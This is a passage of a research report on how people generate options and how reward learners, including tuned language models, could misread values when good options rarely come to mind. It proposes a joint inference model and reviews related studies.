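| Penalty β | Excellent answer starts at 10% | Starts at 0.1% | Starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.7% | 0.0007% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 5% | 0.005% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 75% | 0.3% |
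| 0.1 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 99.8% |

Under the formula, a strong penalty keeps a rare answer rare even though raters would much prefer it, while a weak penalty lets even the one-in-a-million answer become the most likely. Real training only approximates this result. In a common method, the model samples answers, and each sampled answer's reward raises or lowers its probability. A one-in-a-million answer has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 samples. If it never appears, training can make it more likely only indirectly, by rewarding similar answers.

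A tuned model is easier to interpret than a person in one respect, because a developer can compare it with the starting model, whereas nobody can observe a person's generator directly. If β = 1 and tuning has multiplied the odds of the excellent answer over the ordinary one by 7.4, the formula implies that the excellent answer's reward is 2 points higher. The comparison recovers only the reward used in training, which may misrepresent what people value.

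### Samples that lean toward the ideal

There is some direct evidence that real language models reproduce the human pattern of favoring options that are both common and good, though it mostly concerns numbers rather than actions. There is no direct evidence yet that the models acquired this pattern from what comes to people's minds, or that it distorts the models' estimates of what people value.

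Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, adapted the flubbing experiment for GPT-4, then a leading model. They gave it 100 amounts of time that people had spent on "glubbing", an invented hobby, with a grade for each amount. The amounts averaged about 45 hours. The amounts GPT-4 picked as samples averaged 46.7 hours over 100 runs when higher amounts had better grades, 36.5 when lower amounts did, and 45.0 when amounts in the middle did. GPT-4 put the average at about 45 in the first two cases, so the difference between its samples did not come from misjudging what was common.

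The theory does not explain why the shift was much larger toward low numbers than toward high ones. The instruction to "pick a sample number" after a list of grades could also be read as a request for a good number, and people could have read the question about flubbing in a similar way.

Sivaprasad and colleagues then asked GPT-4 for the average, the ideal and a sample value for each of 500 real quantities, using questions such as how many hours of television a person watches in a day. That wording is harder to read as a request for advice. The sample fell on the ideal side of the average for 304 (68%) of the 444 quantities that had usable answers and an ideal different from the average.

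They compared this with the 50% expected by chance, but the proportion could exceed 50% without any influence from ideals. A few very late doctors raise the average delay, so most delays are shorter than average. Since the ideal delay is also shorter than average, most accurate samples would fall on the ideal side. The same problem may affect their medical test, in which GPT-4 acted as a doctor estimating recovery times. Its estimate fell on the ideal side of the average for 26 of 35 sets of symptoms, but the ideal was shorter than the average for 30 of the 35, and recovery times may be skewed in the same way. The glubbing experiment avoids the problem because its amounts were symmetric around their average.

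Models also choose some numbers more often than others. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that models asked for random numbers often chose 7, 42 or values near the middle of the range, and that this bias persisted in more advanced models. When Sivaprasad and colleagues turned randomness off in one test, the sample was 3 for books read in a year, dollars cheated on taxes and daily phone checks, and 4 for daily calories. A model that always answered 3 would appear to lean toward the ideal for both tax cheating and phone checks, because in each case the average is higher than 3 and the ideal is lower than the average. The gap between the two glubbing conditions is better evidence of a lean toward the ideal, because a bias toward certain numbers would affect both conditions.

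### Where the pattern comes from

If models learned the pattern from human text, it should appear before any tuning on demonstrations or ratings. Sivaprasad and colleagues tested untuned and tuned versions of five Llama models. In the untuned versions, the share of samples on the ideal side ranged from 54% to 73% and was significantly above half in all but the smallest Llama 2 model. Tuning raised the share in all five models, for example from 61% to 72% in the smaller Llama 3 model. This suggests that models learn the lean toward the ideal from text and that tuning strengthens it, although the skewed quantities could account for part of the lean in both versions.

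A model's lean toward the ideal could come from its training text without coming from how people generate options. People publish a lot of advice about how much to sleep, exercise and drink. A model trained on both that advice and reports of actual behavior could mix the ideal with the average even if people's first thoughts did not. Sivaprasad and colleagues leave open where the lean comes from.

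They also compared how far models and people leaned toward the ideal on each quantity, and found almost no correlation (−0.02). If models had copied people's first thoughts quantity by quantity, one would expect a positive correlation. But the measure divides each shift by the distance between the average and the ideal, so quantities where the two are close can dominate the result, which could hide a real relationship. For monthly calls to parents, people's first number was 7.0, the average was 5.0 and the ideal was 5.5, which gives a score of about 4. The score for television is only 0.3.

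Ratings offer another explanation. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, studied 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. They used untuned models to measure how predictable each answer's wording was, and found that raters tended to call the more predictable answer more helpful. They describe the reward as

r(y) = true value of y + α · ln P₀(y)

and estimated the weight on typicality, α, at 0.57 with one untuned model and 0.65 with another. Substituting this into the tuned-model formula raises P₀(y) to the power γ = 1 + α/β. Common answers then gain twice, because they start out likely and because raters favor them. If α = 0.57 and β = 1, two equally good answers with starting odds of 10 to 1 end up at about 37 to 1.

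The real effect may be much smaller. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured predictability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the per-token average equals a weight of only 0.0057 on the total, which would hardly change the odds unless β were very small. Raters may also prefer predictable wording because it is easier to follow, since equally correct answers can differ in clarity. The raters were judging answers in front of them, so their preference for typical text can favor common answers without any failure to think of others.

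Models also do not always lose variety at the same stage. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues had versions of one model continue poems, a score for how much the continuations differed fell from 45.4% in the untuned model to 20.8% after training on demonstrations and 10.8% after training on preferences. More than two thirds of the drop came before the model learned from any ratings. By contrast, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which training on demonstrations preserved variety and training on preferences reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the stage with the largest loss depends on the model family, and that some models produce more variety than their target data.

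A model can also pick up a habit from a narrow source. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in the data used after its initial training. Such a habit is little evidence of what comes to mind for people in general.

### Options that people and models write

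A tuned model that keeps giving the same answer may still be able to produce others. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models asked to pick among equally likely options gave the same one more than 94% of the time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that models asked to name a US state repeatedly named a few, such as California and Texas. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a list of states with probabilities, the probabilities closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of text. Asking for several answers with their probabilities also made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. A developer could use such prompts to show raters more unusual answers, but if the answers matched the frequencies in text, an excellent option that is rarely mentioned would still rarely appear.

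*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared options written by people and by models. People who had or were studying for graduate degrees read 164 dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and wrote two more for each: a compromise and an action that reframed the conflict. Models did the same. The table shows how often each source's option won when evaluators compared it with another source's, in a sample of 100.

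| Written by | Compromise, overall | Compromise, feasibility | Reframing, overall | Reframing, feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29% | 33% | 24% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 68% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 57% | 55% | 59% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 57% | 60% | 54% | 34% |

If models can propose better options than the people who write demonstrations, ratings can show that people value things they would not have thought of. But the instructions asked for particular kinds of option, so the results do not show which options come up by default. Better options may also be less varied, since a model could give everyone the same good compromise, while a hundred people would come up with many different ones.

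Choi and colleagues also had people and 15 models choose among the four options in each dilemma. People chose one of the added options 60% of the time when a person had written them and 62% when GPT-5 had. The models did so 41% and 82% of the time. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a developer who replaced human raters with models would risk rewarding the kinds of options that models write, whether or not people prefer them.

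### What models infer about people's values

The choices in these dilemmas also show how much the list of options affects which values people seem to hold. Choi and colleagues had a model label the values behind each chosen option. In dilemmas adapted from film plots, adding the two alternatives to the original two actions raised the share of human choices labeled as wisdom by 5.8 percentage points and lowered the share labeled as truthfulness by 3.5. A learner that saw only choices between the original two would therefore infer somewhat different priorities. The experimenters set both lists, though, so the result doesn't show what happens when people fail to think of an option themselves.

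Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, provide evidence against a large distortion, at least when the options are shown. They showed GPT-5.4 and about 2,900 Americans pairs of life stories that varied in income, length of life, working conditions and other respects, and asked which life they would prefer. They collected the model's answers before publishing the human results, so the model could not have copied them. They estimate that the model correctly inferred the majority preference in 86% to 92% of pairs. For longevity and hardship at work, its choices implied dollar values within 50% of those implied by people's choices.

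A model can learn such preferences from text because people often write about money, health and work, including what they wish they had chosen. The distortion would be more likely for things that people would enjoy but seldom think or write about, and the life stories did not single those out. A model could therefore correctly judge how much people value a long life but still underestimate how much they would enjoy an unfamiliar hobby.

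## How a reward learner could model option generation

A learner can jointly estimate what a person values and what tends to come to their mind, so that it doesn't mistake an option they never thought of for one they disliked. Researchers have already published most of the parts, including models of how options come to mind and how people choose among them, and algorithms that infer a person's values along with their false beliefs or blind spots. No published system appears to combine these parts to handle actions that never came to mind, so the model below is an untested proposal.

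### A model of one decision

The first step is a generator, which gives the chance that a single draw from memory produces option x:

g(x) ∝ f(x) · exp(a · n(x) + b · u(x))

Here f(x) is how common x is in situations of this kind, n(x) is how good or acceptable people generally consider it, and u(x) is its general value to this person. The weights a and b set how much n(x) and u(x) matter, and if both weights are zero, only f(x) matters.

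In the second step, draws continue until K different options have come to mind. People typically report two to four, and more when they have longer to think, so K should depend on the time available. In the third step, the person chooses among these K options by softmax over present value, v(x).

The flubbing experiment supports multiplying frequency by goodness. Phillips, Morris and Cushman used the exponential form for value in their experiment with words. The idea of giving the steps different roles comes from Morris and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues published a similar model based on memory.

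Combining frequency, goodness and general value in one generator is new, and so is the assumption that u(x) is the average of v(x) over the situations the person has met. This assumption links the steps, because learning what someone likes then changes the prediction of what they will think of. Writing the model down requires making such decisions explicit, which is one reason Kolodny asked for computational models.

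Suppose one draw produces pasta 60% of the time, curry 30% and fish stew 10%, and two different dishes come to mind each evening. The stew is worth 2 more than either of the others, and β = 1.

| Dish | Comes to mind | Present value | Share of dinners | Value inferred if all three always came to mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 92% | 0 | 38% | 0 |
| Curry | 78% | 0 | 36% | −0.05 |
| Fish stew | 29% | 2 | 26% | −0.4 |

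A learner that assumed the person considered every dish would rank the stew last, even though it is the best. If the learner instead had an accurate model of how the person generates options, it would rank the stew correctly, because a stew worth no more than pasta would appear at only 15% of dinners.

### Estimating values and the generator together

The learner cannot identify the generator from choices on a fixed menu, so it needs information from outside the person's own record. Other people's lists of options, or large collections of text, could supply f(x). Surveys could supply n(x), and experiments in which people report their thoughts could supply typical settings for a, b and K. These settings should be starting points that the learner can revise for each person, because past value strongly influenced some people in the word experiment and hardly affected others.

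The learner could then proceed as follows:

1. List the feasible options in each recorded situation, with outside estimates of how common and how acceptable each one is.
2. Assign prior probabilities to the person's values and to a, b and K.
3. Start from a guess at all of them.
4. For each recorded choice, work out its probability under the guess by summing over every set of K options that contains it.
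5. Multiply these probabilities together and by the prior probability of the guess. The result is the guess's score.
6. Change one value or setting slightly and work out the new score. If it is higher, keep the change. If it is lower, keep the change with probability equal to the new score divided by the old one.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 many thousands of times. After an initial period, the share of time the search spends on each guess approximates that guess's probability given the choices.

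The method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, is standard. For an option the person rarely thinks of, it should produce a wide range of possible values instead of a confident low estimate. The learner can use the width of the range to decide what to ask about.

Step 4 takes a lot of computation because, for every choice and every guess, the learner has to sum over every set of K options that contains the chosen one. There are only 406 such sets with 30 feasible options and K = 3, but about 166 million with 1,000 options and K = 4.

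Limiting the size of the sets helps most. *Modern column generation for estimating single- and multi-purchase ranked list choice models* (2026) applies such a limit to a related model, in which each type of buyer has a ranked list of acceptable products. Its algorithm builds each list one product at a time and stops at the limit.

The learner can also sample option sets, as Goeree did when there were too many sets of computers to sum over. It could draw a few hundred sets from the generator and average the choice probabilities across them. If the person chose something that rarely comes to mind, nearly all of those sets would lack it, so the learner should put the chosen option into every set and reweight the results to compensate.

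Another shortcut is to consider only a few explanations of what the person wants. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), human observers watched someone stack letter blocks and guessed the word. The model that best matched their guesses proposed a few words that would complete the letters so far, then checked how sensible the moves would be for someone spelling each one. It matched best with two proposals at a time. Its advantage over exact inference was small, since its overlap with people's guesses was 0.33 to 0.36, compared with 0.31 for exact inference. A model that matches people's guesses is also not necessarily accurate, and a learner that considers few explanations may itself overlook the correct one.

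### The closest existing systems

The nearest precedent for inferring values and options together is *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018). It models people as choosing among familiar skills, such as walking or taking a taxi, as well as single steps. Someone crossing a city might take a taxi because they never considered borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if that would be fastest, and Cundy and Filan don't want a learner to conclude that the person likes sitting in taxis.

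One test of the idea used a simulated taxi driver in a world of 25 squares, a few of which were free to enter. The driver knew ready-made routes to certain squares and used them even when they weren't ideal. The learner had to infer from five trips which squares were free. It was given no information about the driver's routes except that there were at most three, each leading to one of 16 squares. It gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, while a standard learner that ignored ready-made routes gave it less than 0.03. In a version where the first learner was given the routes, the standard learner's probability for the true reward fell as it observed more trips.

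The restriction on routes left only about 700 possible sets. Cundy and Filan also studied Wikispeedia, a game in which people try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Their model predicted which of two articles a player was heading for with 62% accuracy, which rose to 66% when they assumed that players knew how to reach certain popular articles. The best fit used about 150 such articles, which they took from the most visited pages because their method could not infer 150 unknown skills. They also warn that discarding unlikely explanations to save time is safe only if the model of people is very good.

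In their model, every individual step remains available, so overlooking a plan makes it less likely but never impossible. To represent an action that doesn't come to mind, the model would have to exclude it from the options the person chooses from.

Evans and colleagues infer a person's values together with their false beliefs and impatience. Their learner considers every combination of values, beliefs, noise and impatience on a grid, as well as whether the person foresees their own impatience. In one test, a simulated person ate at a donut store twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. The learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the cafe, because a detour on one trip looked like an attempt to avoid temptation. A learner that didn't model impatience inferred a preference for donuts.

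One could add an option generator to this list of causes. Without it, the learner has to attribute a person's failure to think of an option to a false belief, impatience or noise. Evans and colleagues checked their results against human judgment, but only 54% of the 50 people who saw the three trips thought the person preferred the cafe, which is too close to half to show much. They list finding a better standard than human judgment as a priority.

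Attention-aware inverse planning, a method from Banerjee and colleagues, is closer in form to the model proposed here. A simulated driver first selects which objects on the road to keep in mind. Each selection's score is how well the driver would do by planning with only those objects, minus one point per object, plus any bias, such as a tendency to ignore ice. The driver picks a selection by softmax and then plans as if nothing else were on the road. The learner sums over the possible selections and looks for the biases that make the observed driving most probable.

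To test the method, they gave 1,000 simulated drivers random biases about ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and tried to recover the biases from 125 trips per driver. The estimates were good for ice and cones but much less accurate for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers attend to parked cars almost whatever their bias, and the bias therefore has little effect on their behavior.

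A second test used 215 simulated drivers in ten real traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. The learner recovered the drivers' biases from about 12 minutes of driving per driver. The inference took three and a half minutes on a laptop, after an hour of preparation on a more powerful machine. It was this fast partly because each driver attended to only one other vehicle at a time, so a scene with 15 other vehicles had 15 possible selections instead of 32,768.

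Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether a standard learner could imitate an inattentive driver by inferring unusual rewards. They gave it the true rewards for the goal, cones and parked cars, and let it add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust the driver's randomness and patience. The inattentive driver had crossed two ice patches about equally often. The imitation mostly crossed the first and avoided the second, and sometimes failed to reach the goal. So behavior alone can sometimes reveal inattention, because a wrong reward cannot always reproduce its effects.

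In all these tests, the attention-aware learner was given the driver's rewards. The method estimates what people overlook given what they value, whereas a reward learner has to estimate both. The drivers were all simulated with the same model of attention that was built into the learner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied people who are still learning what they like. They proved that a learner can recover such a person's values by counting choices if the person chooses by softmax and the person's estimates of their values approach the truth. But this softmax includes every action, so the proof doesn't apply to actions the person never thinks of.

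### How human observers do it

In Jern and colleagues' ranking task, observers saw every option the chooser had. The inverse decision-making model, with no parameters fitted to the observers' answers, predicted their average rankings almost perfectly for choices between bags of candy (a rank correlation of .98) and well for choices between electric shocks (.90).

Observers inferred a stronger liking when someone chose a candy over four others than when they chose it over one. This inference is sound when the chooser saw all five, but it would exaggerate the preference if only two had come to mind. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether observers can judge which options someone considered. Human judgment may also be a poorer guide when every option is bad. For 21 of the 39 observers in the analysis of the shock condition, one simple feature of the choice predicted the rankings better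 than the full model did.

In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), observers had to judge what someone had noticed. A person walks through three mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some of the blocks in the way have gaps, which the person may not notice. Someone who prefers pink but misses the gaps reaches the pink goal in one maze and settles for yellow in the other two, where pink can only be reached through the gaps. A standard learner inferred with high confidence that this person preferred yellow. A learner that jointly estimated the person's values and what they had noticed inferred that they preferred pink.

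Of 100 observers, 70% got this case right, compared with 98% or 99% in each of three easier cases. Their answers correlated more closely with the joint learner's (.97) than with the standard learner's (.76), though only over four cases. But the instructions had warned observers that people might not notice the gaps, and one of the two questions was whether this person had noticed them. So most observers could allow for what someone overlooks when an experimenter drew attention to it, but observers without the warning might do worse.

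The joint learner could succeed where choices from a fixed menu would fail because, in one maze, even someone who missed the gaps could reach the pink goal, and the person went there. An observer in daily life would need a similar occasion, when the person could not miss the option they had otherwise overlooked.

### One reminder compared with a thousand dinners

A learner can prompt a person to consider an option by mentioning it. Suppose two people each eat fish stew at 5% of dinners. The first thinks of it every evening but dislikes it. The second thinks of it at one dinner in 19 and then chooses it 95% of the time. With β = 1 and a single alternative, the stew is worth 2.9 less than the alternative to the first person and 2.9 more to the second.

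Ordinary choices cannot distinguish between the two explanations, as in the earlier example of pasta, curry and leftovers. A learner that starts by assigning them equal probability will still do so after observing a thousand dinners.

Now someone mentions the stew before dinner. The first person accepts 5% of the time and the second 95%, so an acceptance is 19 times as probable if the second explanation is true. One acceptance raises the learner's probability for that explanation from 50% to 95%, and one refusal lowers it to 5%. If the learner had started at 10%, one acceptance would raise the probability to 68% and two to 98%.

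If the person accepts the stew, that is also evidence against the idea that they think of it every evening but are rarely in the mood for it. If they refuse, the learner can't tell whether they dislike stew or just weren't in the mood for it.

These figures assume that the reminder only brings the stew to mind, but the person may also take it as a recommendation or accept out of politeness. The table shows how likely the learner should consider the second explanation, starting from even odds, if people who dislike stew sometimes accept it anyway.

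| How often someone who dislikes stew accepts it when reminded | After one acceptance | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no pressure) | 95% | 5% |
| 30% | 76% | 7% |
| 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% |

Moderate pressure makes an acceptance much weaker evidence but hardly weakens a refusal as evidence, since someone who refuses despite the pressure probably means it. A learner that ignored the pressure in the third row would reach 95% confidence when the evidence supports only 66%.

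A learner could measure the pressure by occasionally mentioning dishes that the person has clearly considered and rejected. If the person accepts those dishes 30% of the time, the second row applies. Naming several dishes at once, well before dinner, should make a reminder feel less like a request. In a university press release published by Medical Xpress (2021), Hsu, one of the fast food study's researchers, suggested getting shoppers to consider sustainable seafood they may have overlooked, without requiring them to buy it.

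A reminder can also have lasting effects. If the second person starts thinking of stew at half of all dinners, they will eat it at nearly half of them without further prompting. The learner should therefore record what it has mentioned, or it will mistake the effect of its own reminder for a change in taste. The problem is worse with forbidden acts, because suggesting one can make it seem more acceptable.

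### Evidence that doesn't require a suggestion

**Listed thoughts.** The learner could ask people after dinner which dishes came to mind. Suppose people forget to list half of the dishes they rejected. The first person would then leave stew off half of their lists, and the second would leave it off nearly all of them. Each list without stew therefore favors the second explanation by about two to one, and five such lists favor it by about 32 to one if the forgetting is independent each time.

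From a person's lists and choices together, a reward learner can estimate an option's value by how often the person picks it when it comes to mind. But if an option never comes to mind, like C in the first worked example, the choices contain no direct evidence about its value, and a list can only show that this evidence is missing.

If longer deliberation raised the stew's chance of coming to mind from one dinner in 19 to one in ten, the second person would eat it at 9.5% of dinners, while the first would stay at 5%. This difference is a weak signal. If the second explanation were true, the learner would need about 170 such dinners on average to get as much evidence as it gets from one acceptance without pressure.

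**Unusual contexts.** Suppose a doctor's advice makes stew more suitable, adding 3 to its value for both people without reminding either of it. The first person, who dislikes stew, would now choose it at about half of dinners. The second would still choose it at about 5%, because they already chose it nearly every time it came to mind. But the advice may also act as a reminder. Morris and colleagues suggest that people in the dental-surgery study searched their memory for foods that were "crispy" or "dry", and someone told to eat soft food might think of stew in the same way.

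Comparing options takes time, so a person who chooses very quickly probably did not weigh many. A slow choice is ambiguous, because the person may have weighed many options, hesitated between two, or struggled to think of any.

Nicholas, Chen and Mattar (2026), in *Flexible decisions arise from resource-rational memory sampling*, tracked people's eyes while they made decisions in front of a blank screen. People looked toward the places where they had earlier seen information relevant to the decision, and these looks influenced what they chose. Eye movements therefore provide a trace of what someone retrieves from memory, without anyone having to ask them. Using this trace requires knowing where the person first saw each item, which an experimenter can arrange but a household assistant usually can't.

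### What an omission says about value

If general value helps bring options to mind, failing to think of an option is a sign that the person doesn't much like it, whereas this report has so far treated it only as missing evidence. Morris and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Peters, Fellows and Sheldon in which patients with damage to a brain region that stores values had trouble generating options.

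Failing to think of an option seems to be only a weak sign that a person places a low value on it. In the first months experiment, the worst month came to mind 50% of the time and the best month 59%, so one failure to think of a month favors the worst over the best by only 50 to 41, or about 1.2 to one. Ten independent failures would favor it by about seven to one, but failures are often not independent. Someone who has never heard of a dish will fail to think of it every evening, and those failures give no information about whether they would like it.

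The joint model handles this through u(x), but only if f(x) doesn't already reflect the person's tastes. If the learner measures how common a dish is by how often this person has eaten it, a dislike will lower both f(x) and u(x), and the learner will count it twice. It will also treat a habit that began by accident as a sign of taste. Estimating f(x) from other people's behavior avoids both problems but ignores how the person's own experience shapes their memory.

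Kalis and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty, arguing that options usually come to mind already with an "evaluative load". They distinguish an option's intrinsic value, the pleasure of doing it, from its extrinsic value, how well it serves a goal. Yoga may have both, since it can be relaxing and improve flexibility. If both kinds of value shape what comes to mind, a person's current goals will influence which options they think of, and a model based only on past enjoyment will lead to wrong conclusions about why some options didn't come to mind. Someone with no interest in flexibility may fail to think of yoga even if they have always enjoyed it.

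### Correcting omissions or respecting them

Even a learner that knew why an option was missing would have to decide what to do about it. Rane and colleagues give examples in which it should clearly correct the omission. Some people want financial support but don't apply because they don't know they are eligible. A driver may merge toward a car in a blind spot without wanting to hit it. In such cases the person would welcome the information, and a learner that mistook the omission for a preference would work against them. This mistake could also make the omission permanent. An assistant that never mentions fish stew because its owner never cooks it removes one way the owner might think of it.

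Other omissions seem to reflect what a person values. A cashier may never have thought of stealing from the till because they are honest, and few people would want an assistant to point out the opportunity. Some people also work to keep an option out of mind, as when someone who has given up drinking takes a route home that passes no bars. If a learner estimated this person's values from what they would do when constantly reminded of alcohol, it would be relying on their behavior under the conditions they had chosen to avoid.

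In the earlier example of minor rules, the person who rarely thought of breaking a rule broke one on 7% of occasions. Ignoring option generation raised the inferred dislike of breaking a rule from 1 to 4.5, compared with a gain of 2 from breaking it. An assistant that acted for this person and always picked the option with the highest value would break the rule every time if it used the corrected estimate, but never if it used the wrong one. The more accurate estimate of the person's values would therefore lead to behavior much less like their own.

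This is a reason to use the corrected values to predict what people will do, but not as the only guide when acting for them. An assistant acting for someone could use the corrected estimate while leaving out options the person would not want considered.

The assistant can use the generator to distinguish roughly between the two kinds of omission. If an option rarely comes to mind because it is uncommon, the omission is probably an oversight, and the assistant can mention it. If it rarely comes to mind because people consider it wrong, the omission may reflect a commitment, and the assistant should not act on the option without permission. But norms can also keep people from thinking of options they would be glad to have. A young woman whose family believes that university is not for girls may never think of applying, and an assistant that treated this omission as her own commitment would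 be enforcing her family's view.

An assistant could ask a person which kinds of suggestions they want, rather than propose a particular act. The young woman could say whether she wants to hear about courses and careers that nobody in her family has tried, and the cashier could say they don't want to hear about ways to break the law. Such questions avoid the pressure of a specific suggestion, but they don't fully solve the original problem. If the young woman says she isn't interested, she may have only her family's idea of a career in mind.
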